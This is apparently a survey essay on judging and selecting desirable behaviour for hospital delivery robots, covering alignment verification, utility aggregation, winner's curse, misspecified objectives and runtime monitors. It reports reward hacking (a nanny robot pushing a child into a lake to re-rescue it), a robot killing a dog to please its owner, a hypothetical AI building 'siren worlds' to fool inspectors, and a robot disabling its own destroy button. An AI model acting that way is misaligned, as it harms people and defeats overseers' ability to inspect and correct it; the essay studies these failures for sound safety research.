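Suppose the demonstrations make a path along the wall 60 percent likely and a path that cuts the corner 40 percent likely. People let the robot continue in 90 percent of cases on the first path and in 30 percent on the second. Multiplying these gives 0.54 and 0.12, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the path along the wall a probability of 82 percent. A robot's predictability is the average log-probability per step of the path it takes.

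Pagliarani and colleagues call these estimates proxies and want developers to check them against questionnaires and against how well people anticipate the robot's movements. Predictability is only one part of desirability, since a robot that blocks every bed in the same way is very predictable but undesirable.

All these methods record what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of bad things. Rolf and Crook, in *What if*, suggest that robots facing new situations could learn to value expected social acceptance. They concede that such robots would inherit human flaws, and point to Milgram's obedience experiments. In one of their examples, a household robot notices how much a neighbour's barking dog annoys the robot's owner, and injures or kills the dog to please him. The owner's reactions alone would not teach the robot that this is wrong, so it matters whose approval the developers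 record.

### A short test of a robot's values

If a robot chooses its actions using a reward function, developers can also check whether that function agrees with what people want. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) presents a test for this in which a robot answers a small number of questions. The same test should work for many different robots.

The definition of alignment uses the human's reward function. Let V(s) be the average discounted reward that the robot's behaviour earns from state s onwards, and V*(s) the most that any behaviour could earn from there. The robot is aligned within a tolerance ε if

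V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

If the best possible behaviour would earn 20 points starting at the pharmacy door and the robot earns 18.5 on average, the gap is 1.5, which is acceptable for ε = 2 but not for ε = 1. The condition has to hold in every state, including rare ones, whereas expected desirability gives rare situations little weight.

The test may make mistakes, but only within two limits:

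- A robot whose gap exceeds ε in some state passes with a probability of at most δ_fpr, the permitted false-positive rate.
- A robot whose gap is at most ε everywhere fails with a probability of at most δ_fnr, the permitted false-negative rate.

Brown and colleagues look for the shortest test that stays within both limits. A hospital would presumably want a much stricter limit on false positives than on false negatives, because a false positive puts an unsuitable robot in its corridors, while a false negative only makes some extra work for the manufacturer.

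The test can be short if the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the features are deliveries and near-collisions, and people's weights are (1, −5). A near-collision then cancels out five deliveries. The tester asks which of two futures the robot prefers:

| Future | Deliveries | Near-collisions | Value with people's weights (1, −5) | Value with a robot's weights (1, −1) |
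|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

People prefer A. The robot with weights (1, −1) chooses B and fails.

This one question rules out many other robots. A robot with weights (w₁, w₂) prefers A only if w₁ > 3w₁ + w₂, that is, if w₂ < −2w₁. If each robot is a point on a plane, the boundary of this condition is a straight line through the origin, and all robots on the wrong side fail. With more than two features, the boundary is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and each question cuts the space of possible weights in half.

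A robot with weights (1, −3) still passes, so the tester asks two more questions. Under people's weights, four deliveries with one near-collision are worse than doing nothing (−1 against 0), but six deliveries with one near-collision are better (1 against 0). A robot that agrees with both must penalise a near-collision by between four and six times the value of a delivery. Any such robot would also answer the question about A and B correctly, so the tester can drop that question.

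A robot with a penalty of 4.5 behaves just like one with a penalty of 5 unless it faces a choice where the difference changes which action is best, so the tester doesn't need to find out whether the penalty is exactly 5. Brown and colleagues therefore pair each action that is best for the human in a given state with each worse action in that state. For every pair, the robot's weights must give the best action a strictly higher value than the worse one. If all these conditions hold, every action the robot considers optimal is also optimal for the human. Many of the conditions follow from others, and a standard method called linear programming removes them.

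The inequalities have to be strict to rule out robots with no preferences. If a robot's weights are all zero, every action is optimal, including the right one, so the robot might do anything.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot crosses an island on a grid. It gets 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 for each ordinary square, and loses 50 for entering the water. Two questions are enough to check any rational robot there: whether it prefers the goal to more walking, and whether it prefers walking to the water. A rational robot always picks an action with the highest expected total under its own reward function. Without this assumption, a tester could not infer anything from a correct answer on the island about what the robot does elsewhere.

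The paper also proves that two questions can cover infinitely many environments that share the same states and rewards. But these questions are very large, because the tester has to build two special environments and the robot has to reveal its complete behaviour in each.

If the tolerance ε is above zero, the tester can keep only the questions whose two futures differ by at least ε. With ε = 2, only the question about A and B would remain from the delivery example, because its futures differ by 3 points. A very cautious robot with weights (1, −8) would then pass. It would choose doing nothing over making six deliveries with one near-collision, but that choice is only 1 point worse by people's weights.

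Brown and colleagues first tried their tests on random grid worlds where the human's reward was known. When the tester could ask for the robot's weights or preferences, the tests classified every robot correctly, as the theory predicts. If a tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might choose differently the next time. The researchers compared three methods of picking states to ask about. The most accurate method used whole routes chosen to be informative about the reward. Another method used only the states behind the necessary conditions, which took fewer questions but let more misaligned robots pass. Picking the states where a wrong action would reduce the reward most took far more questions, many of them redundant.

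The researchers then used a driving simulation in which nobody writes the reward down. A program with a hidden reward function answered questions by choosing one of two car trajectories, and software built a test from its answers. Collecting more than 50 answers improved the tests only slightly. The best tests were 100 percent accurate, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions the program had answered. In a small pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was 72 percent accurate.

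The simulated person chose by a linear reward over features the software knew about, and real people may not choose that way. The 72 percent accuracy also doesn't show how many of the mistakes were bad robots that passed. The method seems promising for robots that plan with an explicit reward, provided their answers come from the same reward that drives the motors. But many delivery robots follow rules or a trained network and have no preferences to report. Even a robot with perfect reward weights can hit a bed if it misjudges the distance.

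### Utilities of moments and of whole futures

Adding up rewards for single states can produce absurd results. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) describes an imaginary robot nanny that maximises its total utility. A state in which a child has been rescued from a lake is worth 0.5, and a state in which the child is in the water is worth −0.2, since the child may not drown. Each push and rescue adds 0.3 to the total, so the robot keeps pushing the child into the lake. The vacuum cleaner that dumps out dirt to clean it up again earns its points in the same way.

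Each utility looks reasonable by itself, so the fault lies in how they are combined. Yun and colleagues consider three functions that score a complete sequence of states:

- The mean is the average utility of all the states.
- The blame function ignores good states. It adds up the negative utilities after the first state and divides by the number of bad states in the whole sequence, including the first.
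- The occurrence function does the same, but first divides each negative utility by the number of times that state has occurred so far.

Leaving out the first state makes sense if the robot isn't responsible for the situation it finds. The functions give these scores:

| Sequence | Mean | Blame | Occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child in water, then rescued | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Child in water, rescued, in water again, rescued again | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
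| Child in water, robot goes home | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The mean doesn't distinguish the honest rescue from the one followed by a push. The other two functions do, and they also rank a rescue above going home. But they score the rescue itself 0, the same as the moment when the robot found the child.

This is hard to avoid, because some of the properties that Yun and colleagues want conflict. Under "non-recovery", nothing that happens later can make up for a loss, so extending a sequence never raises its score. Under "weak additivity", adding a good state never lowers the score. A function with both properties must leave the score unchanged when a good state is added, so it can never reward a rescue. The properties conflict more plainly on sequences with only one state, where one property requires a score of 0 and another requires the score to equal the utility of that state.

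Two further properties conflict when a robot repeats a harm. "Redundancy" requires each repetition to matter less than the one before, while "increasing losses" requires each further loss to be larger. None of the three functions has increasing losses.

The occurrence function has a worse problem, which is that repeating a harm can improve the score, although the paper lists non-recovery among this function's properties. Suppose the child starts safely on the shore. If the robot pushes the child in and rescues it once, the score is −0.20. If the robot does this twice, the bad states contribute −0.10 and −0.05, for a total of −0.15. Under the blame function, the score stays at −0.20 however often the robot pushes the child in.

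Developers can avoid much of this by asking people to compare whole futures. People can prefer an afternoon on the shore to an afternoon of pushes and rescues without an aggregation formula. Developers could also keep the sum and subtract points for pushing, since the results of Brown and colleagues also hold for rewards that depend on actions. However, this only works for harmful acts that somebody has thought of. Yun and colleagues, who present their ideas as preliminary, argue that a full solution would have to deal with blame, causation and intention, but a recording of the robot's movements shows very little about intention.

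### When people disagree

Suppose a hospital compares three designs: one that waits for beds, one that is quiet, and one that is fast. Three people rank them as follows:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Waits for beds | Quiet | Fast |
| Patient | Quiet | Fast | Waits for beds |
| Pharmacist | Fast | Waits for beds | Quiet |

Two of the three prefer the waiting robot to the quiet one, two prefer the quiet one to the fast one, and two prefer the fast one to the waiting one. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle with no winner. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining such rankings is satisfactory in every respect.

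Averaging numerical utilities avoids the circle, but it requires a common scale. Suppose the nurse rates one design 0.4 higher than another, and the patient rates it 0.2 lower. The average favours the nurse's choice. But if one point on the patient's scale stands for three times as much as one on the nurse's, the patient's 0.2 is worth 0.6 on the nurse's scale, and the patient's choice should win. Stretching one person's scale doesn't change what that person prefers, so their choices can't reveal the right conversion, and someone has to decide how much each person counts.

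Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks AI systems may be able to escape Arrow's theorem, which relies on the assumption that one person's preferences can't be compared with another's. He is more worried about theorems from population ethics, where the competing goals themselves seem to rule out a satisfactory compromise. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts with a population in which everyone is very happy:

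1. Make everyone in it a little happier, and add a large number of people whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't seem to make things worse.
2. Share well-being equally among all of them, at a level just above that of the newcomers. If there are enough newcomers, people who dislike inequality will consider this at least as good.
3. Make everyone slightly happier again, but keep their well-being very low. This is clearly better.
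4. The final population, whose lives are all barely worth living, must therefore be better than the original one. But most people also believe that some very happy population is at least as good as any population of that kind.

No complete ranking can respect all four judgements. Eckersley concludes from results like this that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense.

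One objection is that present systems don't decide who will exist. Eckersley answers that the same tensions already affect small decisions, such as when software helps to allocate doctors' time or laboratory tests. This theorem still seems mostly irrelevant to a delivery robot, because the robot's design doesn't change the size of the population. The concern is more realistic for a dispatch system that repeatedly serves one ward before another, since it has to weigh total benefit against fairness.

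Eckersley argues that learning a compromise from people wouldn't solve the problem, because their own choices between pairs of options would contradict each other, and a learned utility would have to violate some of them. Setting an exchange rate between the goals doesn't help either. If you add total well-being to average well-being, the average becomes irrelevant once the population grows large enough. Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. Michael Huemer, for example, defends the view that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a view into a machine while there is so little agreement about it.

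His own proposal is to mark some pairs in the ranking as "uncertain". He proves that at least two comparisons in such a circle must then be uncertain. If only one were uncertain, following the chain of certain comparisons from one end to the other would settle it.

Eckersley admits that none of an uncertain robot's options, such as doing nothing, choosing at random or asking a human, is ideal. The proposal works better at design time, when evaluators who can't rank two controllers can report what each group of people gains and loses, and leave the choice to the hospital. It would be a mistake to hide the disagreement in an average that looks precise.

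### Measuring what people are able to do

To avoid asking people about their goals, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) bases the robot's objective on human power, the ability to reach many possible goals. The robot needs a list of goals that people might have and a model of how they would pursue each one, but it doesn't need to know which goals they actually have.

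Let C be the chance that a person will reach a given goal, reduced if it takes a long time. The person's power, with the parameter value the paper recommends, is

I = log₂(sum of C² over all possible goals).

Suppose a patient can reach the toilet, the garden, the lift or the day room with certainty. Her power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a parked robot reduces the chance of reaching two of them to 0.5, her power falls to log₂(1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or about 1.3 bits. Squaring C gives more weight to reliable options, so two certain goals count for more than four that each have a 50 percent chance.

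To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂(sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people),

where a higher ξ gives more protection to those with little power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of 1 bit. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, it is only about 0.68. Taking a person's last bit of power can't be made up for by giving one other person, who also has 1 bit, any amount of additional power. With ξ = 2, not even gains for three such people would be enough.

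The paper derives these formulas from stated principles and works out how a robot would act in simple model situations. If people give a wrong order 10 percent of the time and lose little by waiting, the robot asks for one confirmation before it obeys. It also avoids offering so many options that people choose badly. It usually lets people pause it, but for most parameter values it disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach their goals.

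Evaluators could calculate how much power people have in each simulated future and include it in the score. This would reveal a robot that blocks doors, even if no patient complained. Human judgement is still necessary, because the measure rates the future with the disabled button highly and many hospitals would not want such a robot. Power also differs from satisfaction, since a noisy robot that makes it easier to reach a garden nobody visits increases people's power but keeps them awake.

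### Language models as simulated people and judges

Developers may want to score millions of futures, but people get tired after rating a few hundred. They may also need to know how people will react to a robot over several weeks. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) uses a language model to play the user of a household robot. The robot tries to predict what the user will need and moves objects without being asked.

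Earlier studies compared such a robot's actions with a fixed record of what a person had done, but a record can't react when the robot puts the cereal bowl in the wrong place. In the new simulation, based on records of daily routines in three simulated households, the language model decides whether to accept the robot's action, undo it, or take the object somewhere else. The researchers measure how many fewer actions the user takes with the robot than without it.

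In this test, the F1 scores of two earlier methods fell, from 0.634 to 0.216 for SLaTe-PRO and from 0.677 to 0.002 for STREAK. F1 combines the share of the robot's actions that were useful with the share of useful actions it found, and 1 is a perfect score. STREAK left the simulated user so much to undo that it added 160 percent to the original number of actions. A new method by Patel and Chernova saved 17.7 percent of the user's actions, compared with 44.4 percent for a robot that knew the future.

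The result also depended heavily on the simulated person. The researchers repeated the test with a simple scripted user, who follows the usual routine and fetches objects from wherever the robot left them. STREAK saved 20.3 percent of actions with this user, slightly more than SLaTe-PRO, but it had performed very badly with the user simulated by a language model. Patel and Chernova say that studies with real users should check whether the language model is a realistic substitute. Their measure also counts every action equally, so it covers effort but not annoyance or danger.

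Language models can also judge desirability directly. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind created ASIMOV, a collection of situations and instructions for robots, to test how well models do this (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). A model has to classify each instruction as undesirable or not. The team chose desirability as the measure because it covers preferences as well as injuries.

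Part of ASIMOV starts with real images of homes and offices. One model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw or a small child, and another edits the image. The first model then writes several contexts for the new image, with harmless and harmful instructions for each. The context matters because grasping a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. Other parts use hospital injury reports and moral dilemmas. People voted on the labels of 1,140 of the 2,273 evaluation instructions, but none of the 2.9 million training instructions has a human label.

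The researchers also gave the models written rules of behaviour, called "constitutions". With the best automatically generated constitution, a model agreed with the benchmark's labels in 84.3 percent of cases, more often than with no constitution or with rules written by people. For one generated constitution, automatic amendments raised agreement from 68.7 to 80.6 percent.

Whether 84.3 percent is good depends partly on how often people agree with one another, which can't be seen from labels decided by vote. That accuracy would be too low for scoring controllers if the model judged simulated deliveries no better than it judged ASIMOV. Suppose it misjudges 15.7 percent of desirable futures and 15.7 percent of undesirable ones. A controller with 2 percent undesirable futures would appear to have 17.1 percent, and one with 1 percent would appear to have 16.4 percent. Nearly all the futures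 the model flagged as undesirable would be false alarms. Developers could still use it to select futures for people to review, although it would miss about one undesirable future in six.

Google DeepMind has since extended the benchmark. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes ASIMOV-2.0, which covers more real injury scenarios and adds generated videos and tasks about a robot's physical limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents the results and finds that models perform differently on text than on other kinds of input. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, every major model in that study violated at least 30 percent of the constraints when it had to consider a robot's physical limits, the laws of physics and images together. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all date from 2025, so newer ones may do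 better. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how models that direct a robot handle safety and uncertainty.

No general benchmark can supply all the judgements a particular hospital needs. Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend one constitution for all robots, because rules have to fit local laws, cultures and institutions. *ARC* similarly points out that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but doesn't determine what a specific robot may do at a specific site. For example, the people who work and sleep in a ward should judge whether a robot may enter it at night.

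## What happens when designs are selected by their score

Suppose a hospital uses an agreed desirability utility to choose one controller out of many. Even if each controller's score is right on average, the winner's score is usually too high, because a design with lucky test runs is more likely to win. And if the utility leaves out something people care about, the hospital may favour designs that sacrifice it.

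### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose that 100 designs all have a true expected desirability of 0.80, and that each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. An average over 100 runs has an error of this size if the utilities of single deliveries have a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about

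0.80 + 2.51 × 0.02 ≈ 0.85,

although no design is worth more than 0.80.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if all the estimates are unbiased. Statisticians also call this the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, so designs of equal value are an extreme case.

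Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this. If the true values have a standard deviation of s, the errors have a standard deviation of e, and both are normally distributed, the winner's score is too high by an average of

κ · e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are designs. With a mean true value of 0.80 and with s and e both 0.02, the formula gives these results:

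| Designs compared | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.844 | 0.822 |
| 100 | 0.871 | 0.835 |
| 1,000 | 0.892 | 0.846 |

Random error of this kind is a reason to distrust the winner's score, but comparing more designs still leads to a better one. *Valuing Winners* distinguishes two measures of the exaggeration. With 100 designs, the winner's score is about 0.04 above the winning design's true value but only about 0.02 above the true value of the best design, which may have lost by luck. A hospital needs the first figure because it will be using the winning design.

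Developers can correct the winner's score without further runs by multiplying its lead over the average design by s²/(s² + e²). In this example, that halves the lead and lowers the score from 0.871 to about 0.835. Developers have to estimate s and e, and the formula assumes normal distributions. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a correction that doesn't need that assumption and allows the candidates' errors to depend on one another, as they do when all controllers face the same simulated situations.

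### Rescoring the winner

A simpler method is to run the winner again in fresh situations and ignore its old score. The new errors are independent of the old ones, so the new score is right on average. Among the 100 equal designs, the winner's score would drop back to about 0.80. But if the developers then test the runner-up, and the next design, until one passes, they are selecting by luck again.

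Hu and Tang studied the effect of reusing the same test many times. Language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and a program kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a small set of questions. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites were real improvements. In the main study, the final score on the small set was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 other questions when the small set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A team that spends months tuning a robot controller on the same few hundred simulated deliveries is doing much the same thing.

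Fresh runs can't remove an error in the simulator. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no method can do better than random assignment. It then applies a published method that estimates a model from past data and uses the model's predictions both to choose assignments and to evaluate them. The method reports employment gains of around 60 percent. The paper also constructs examples in which the gains remain exaggerated even if a separate model, trained on separate data, does the evaluation. Splitting the data removes chance errors, but both models can share the same bias.

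If a simulated floor has too much grip, for example, late braking looks safe in every run, and the comparison favours controllers that brake late. The winning controller therefore needs real runs. Badithela and colleagues' method of pairing real and simulated runs can correct the error, but developers should make the pairs with the winning controller, because the simulator may be more wrong about a controller that won because of its errors than about an average one.

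### When the score leaves something out

Even perfect runs don't help if the utility is incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse this with a model that has five premises:

- People care about L attributes of the world, and they prefer more of each.
- The score counts only J of these attributes, where J is less than L, and it rises with each attribute it counts.
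- Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, one attribute can rise only if another falls.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The machine changes the world step by step and eventually pushes the score as high as resources allow.

Suppose people want a delivery robot to be fast, to avoid collisions and to keep patients calm, but the score covers only speed and collisions. A robot that rushes past a patient with 20 centimetres to spare does well on both. Keeping more distance or slowing down would use up corridor space or time, both of which are limited.

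Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. They add up four attributes to get people's utility and limit the sum of the squared attributes. The same formulas with the robot's three attributes and a limit of 75 give the following values, if speed and collision avoidance rise together:

| Stage | Speed | Collision avoidance | Calm | Score | People's utility |
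|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Highest score | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0 | 12.2 | 12.2 |

People gain at first, because the robot was slow and clumsy and patients were very calm. After the middle stage, the score keeps rising, but people's utility falls and ends below its starting level.

The first theorem is that if the process settles, all the omitted attributes end up at their lowest values. If any calm were left, the machine could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise the score. People can still end up better off. If they cared a tenth as much about calm as about speed, their utility would rise from 6.8 at the start to 12.2 at the highest score.

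The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Formally, the first condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility at least u is compact. This holds, for example, if each attribute adds less and less utility, relative to the resources it takes, as it increases. In the table, calm can't fall below 0, so the loss is limited.

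Real designs also waste resources, so some improvements can raise both the score and people's utility. A better route planner, for example, might make a robot both faster and less frightening. The conflict in the model starts when developers run out of such improvements.

### Two remedies

One remedy is to let the machine improve the score only in ways that leave the attributes it omits unchanged. Any improvement in the score then benefits people. A hospital could require, for instance, that patients rest and walk as calmly as they did before the robot came. But someone has to think of this requirement or restrict the robot's effects in general, which is difficult when the robot's job is to move things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this approach to remain hard to apply reliably.

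The other remedy is for people to review the results regularly and change the score. At each step, the score should cover the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the gain in utility per unit of resources. At the start of the robot example, the sensitivity is about 0.17 for both speed and collision avoidance and 0.07 for calm, so it is right to score the robot on speed and collisions. At the middle stage, all three sensitivities are 0.10, so people should stop or change the score.

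This guarantees an improvement only if the steps are small and the machine doesn't waste resources. A wasteful machine could give up a lot of calm for a tiny gain in speed before anyone checked. If we can't assume the machine is efficient, we can rule out a loss only by switching it off immediately. In the model, combining both remedies leads to the best state that resources allow.

Developers can apply the second remedy at design time by selecting in several small rounds. Patients and staff watch the winner of each round in simulation or in a mock corridor, and the developers revise the utility before the next round. People can only report a loss they notice, so it helps to show them scenes from the patient's position rather than from overhead.

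### Siren worlds

Inspection can also fail, and Armstrong's blog post *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* argues that a wide search makes this likely. It starts with a malicious superintelligent AI that is only allowed to propose future worlds for people to inspect. People check each world using their values, some summary measures and whatever questions occur to them. These checks are much simpler than the world itself, so the AI can design a "siren world" that passes them all but hides enormous suffering where nobody looks.

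Armstrong then argues that the problem doesn't require an AI. Siren worlds are possible whether or not anyone designs them, so a search through all possible worlds will find them too. It will also find "marketing worlds", which hide no deliberate evil but are as good as possible at impressing an inspector. A good world is unlikely to outscore these, since the people in it don't spend their time proving to observers that they are happy. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem, because the search will then select for worlds that pass those checks as well.

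One commenter objected that nobody can simulate whole universes, let alone search through them. Armstrong replied that people might still ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice and then approve or reject them, which is close to the original case. His reply seems right for a very capable planner, and Hibbard designed his safeguards against messages hidden in simulated futures for that situation. It does not seem to apply to a delivery robot's controller, which does not plan how to win people's approval.

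Engineers who compare a few dozen controllers they wrote themselves are unlikely to encounter a siren. If one controller in a million looked excellent but was secretly terrible, a set of 30 unrelated controllers would have a 0.003 percent chance of including one. Armstrong thinks that even the 33 million worlds produced by 25 yes-or-no decisions are unlikely to include a marketing world, provided that none of the options is itself optimised to pass inspection. These estimates are informal, and nobody knows how common such worlds are.

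Learned controllers may violate that condition. A training procedure can try millions of settings, so each of 30 trained controllers may already be the winner of a very large search. If training used the same utility and simulator as the final comparison, mistakes in either may already have shaped every candidate. The simulated worker that collected points for near misses in Huck and colleagues' tests came from such a search. A manufacturer that knows a hospital's acceptance test can also tune its robot to pass, so the hospital should keep some of its test situations secret.

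Comparing only a few designs also doesn't protect against a common fault. If ten of the 30 controllers are faster because they pass very close to patients, and the score ignores whether patients are frightened, one of these ten will probably get the top score. The same could happen with only three candidates. For a delivery robot, this danger seems much more realistic than a siren.

### Limiting the search or accepting a good enough design

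Armstrong suggests searching less hard. People could choose at random among the worlds they find acceptable, or take the first acceptable one, an idea Armstrong credits to a commenter. Siren and marketing worlds are rare, so most acceptable worlds should be what they seem. But a small search may find nothing good. Armstrong guesses that a thousand random worlds would almost certainly include no siren worlds but also no worlds worth having, and that finding good ones might take a trillion random worlds.

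This is less of a problem for engineers, because they don't pick controllers at random. Thirty designs by competent people will usually include several decent ones, so engineers lose little by stopping at thirty.

A threshold reduces the winner's curse but doesn't remove it. Suppose again that all designs are worth 0.80, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the hospital accepts any design that scores at least 0.82. About 16 percent of the designs pass, with an average score of 0.83. That overstates their worth by 0.03, compared with 0.05 for the best of 100, so the hospital still has to rescore the design it picks. Stricter acceptance rules don't reliably solve the problem either. Hu and Tang tried several, including one that required a rewrite to win on a second set of questions, and none led to better final results than keeping every apparent improvement.

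When the score omits an attribute, the result depends on the threshold. In the table, a developer who improves the robot until it scores 10 reaches the best design for people, while one who insists on 12 gets a robot with a calm value of at most 1.7. Nobody can find the right threshold from the score alone, because the score keeps rising after designs start getting worse for people. But high thresholds are riskier, which is a good reason not to demand the last few hundredths of a point.

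### Keeping several utilities

Developers can also score the finalists with several plausible utility functions and reject any design that does badly on one of them. Eckersley's argument for leaving some comparisons uncertain lends some support to this approach. Suppose design A scores 0.90 on two utilities and 0.55 on a third that penalises close passes, while design B scores 0.83 on all three. B is the safer choice, and developers can use the gap in A's scores to decide which of its futures to examine.

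This only works if at least one of the utilities includes the missing attribute. If none of them accounts for frightened patients, they may all give the wrong robot the highest score. Asking different groups to write the utilities separately is therefore more useful than varying the weights in one formula.

### Translating a utility into obligations

The behaviour a utility rewards isn't obvious from a list of weights. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2022) translate a utility into statements about what a machine that maximises it ought to do in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*. Their method works on a model that specifies the machine's possible states and actions, the probabilities of the results, and the rewards.

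The software first finds the actions with the highest expected utility. It then uses the model checker PRISM to check whether a given statement is true after each of these actions. If it is true after all of them, the statement is an obligation. Suppose one action leads to futures worth 10 or 5 with equal probability, for an average of 7.5, and the best alternative is worth 7, so the first action is optimal. If the robot delivers the medicine in both of that action's futures, it has an obligation to deliver the medicine. If it frightens a patient in one of the two, it also has an obligation to ensure at least a 50 percent chance of frightening a patient. A designer who sees this second obligation will want to change the utility.

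Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give a similar example of a nurse robot. Its designer expects it to be obligated to help a patient eventually, but might be surprised that it is also obligated to speed away afterwards with a probability of at least 40 percent.

There can be more than 100,000 statements, even counting only short ones, and most are trivial, so the tool learns what interests the designer. The designer rates ten random obligations from 0 to 100, then rates one new suggestion in each of 20 rounds. The tool then generates ten obligations that it predicts will be interesting.

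In the pilot study, four computer science graduate students used the tool on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Each move succeeds 70 percent of the time and otherwise goes in a wrong direction. The students then rated the ten obligations the tool generated, mixed in with ten random ones. The generated obligations averaged 66 points and the random ones 13. On average, 95 percent of the obligations in each student's top-rated quarter came from the tool.

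The study had only four participants and its task had no ethical content, as the researchers acknowledge, so this is early evidence that the tool can filter out trivial statements. The students rated how interesting the obligations were, but the researchers did not test whether reading them helps people find a mistake in a utility. The method also needs a model with labels for everything that matters. It can reveal that a utility rewards speeding only if "speeding" is a label in the model, so the list will omit anything the designer didn't think of, such as frightened patients.

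Many delivery robots don't maximise a utility, but developers could still use the obligations to learn what kind of behaviour their score favours before they compare any designs.

### Comparing a design with not deploying it

A hospital can't tell from a score of 0.83 whether the robot is worth having. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose two reference points for judging how bad a machine's performance is in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the machine. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a world of randomly arranged matter. Formally, this course of events has the simplest probability distribution that is independent of people's preferences.

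Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value).

In the paper's grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the baseline comes from the good state that people have already created, and 3.7 from the improvements they would make without the machine. A machine with a value of 3.9 would lose half of the baseline value, so its performance would be catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the distance to the orthogonal value. The definition makes sense only if the baseline is above the orthogonal value, which the researchers expect in realistic cases.

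Developers of a delivery robot can get a baseline by simulating the hospital without robots, where staff carry everything, and scoring it like any other candidate. If the baseline scores 0.84, a robot that scores 0.83 makes things slightly worse. Robots can have this effect, as in Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation, where adding two robots made late deliveries more common. The comparison with the baseline also requires a complete utility. In the table with the three attributes, the highest-scoring robot is worse for people than the starting point, but comparing only speed and collisions would make it look twice as good.

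The orthogonal value is much less useful here. The researchers developed it for machines powerful enough to undo much of what people have built, and illustrate it with the game Minecraft, where it corresponds to the loss of an entire city. Suppose deliveries without robots are worth 0.80 on average, the orthogonal value is −10,000, and people rate a death at −2,000. Controller B, which occasionally kills a patient, is then worth 0.70, and its performance is catastrophic to a degree of only about 0.00001. Like the desirability score, this definition of catastrophic performance uses an expected value, so a hospital still needs a separate limit on the probability of a death.

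## Monitoring and intervening while the robot runs

The design a hospital selects will still meet situations nobody simulated. A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches the robot in operation and warns or intervenes when the robot breaks a condition. It checks only the current run, so it doesn't have to search through 2^200 sequences. But it may detect a problem too late to prevent harm.

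### From a condition to a verdict

Toyota's Potaro robots must get the right of way before they enter a narrow corridor. An engineer could write this in temporal logic as

always (enter → (no "leave" since "grant")).

This means that whenever the robot enters, it has received the right of way and has not left the corridor since. Software can usually turn such a formula into a small state machine. One bit of memory is enough here: "grant" sets it to yes, "leave" sets it to no, and entering while it is no violates the condition. The monitor reads events in the order in which they happen:

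| Event | Right of way | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | yes | no violation so far |
| Enter | yes | no violation so far |
| Leave | no | no violation so far |
| Enter | no | violated |

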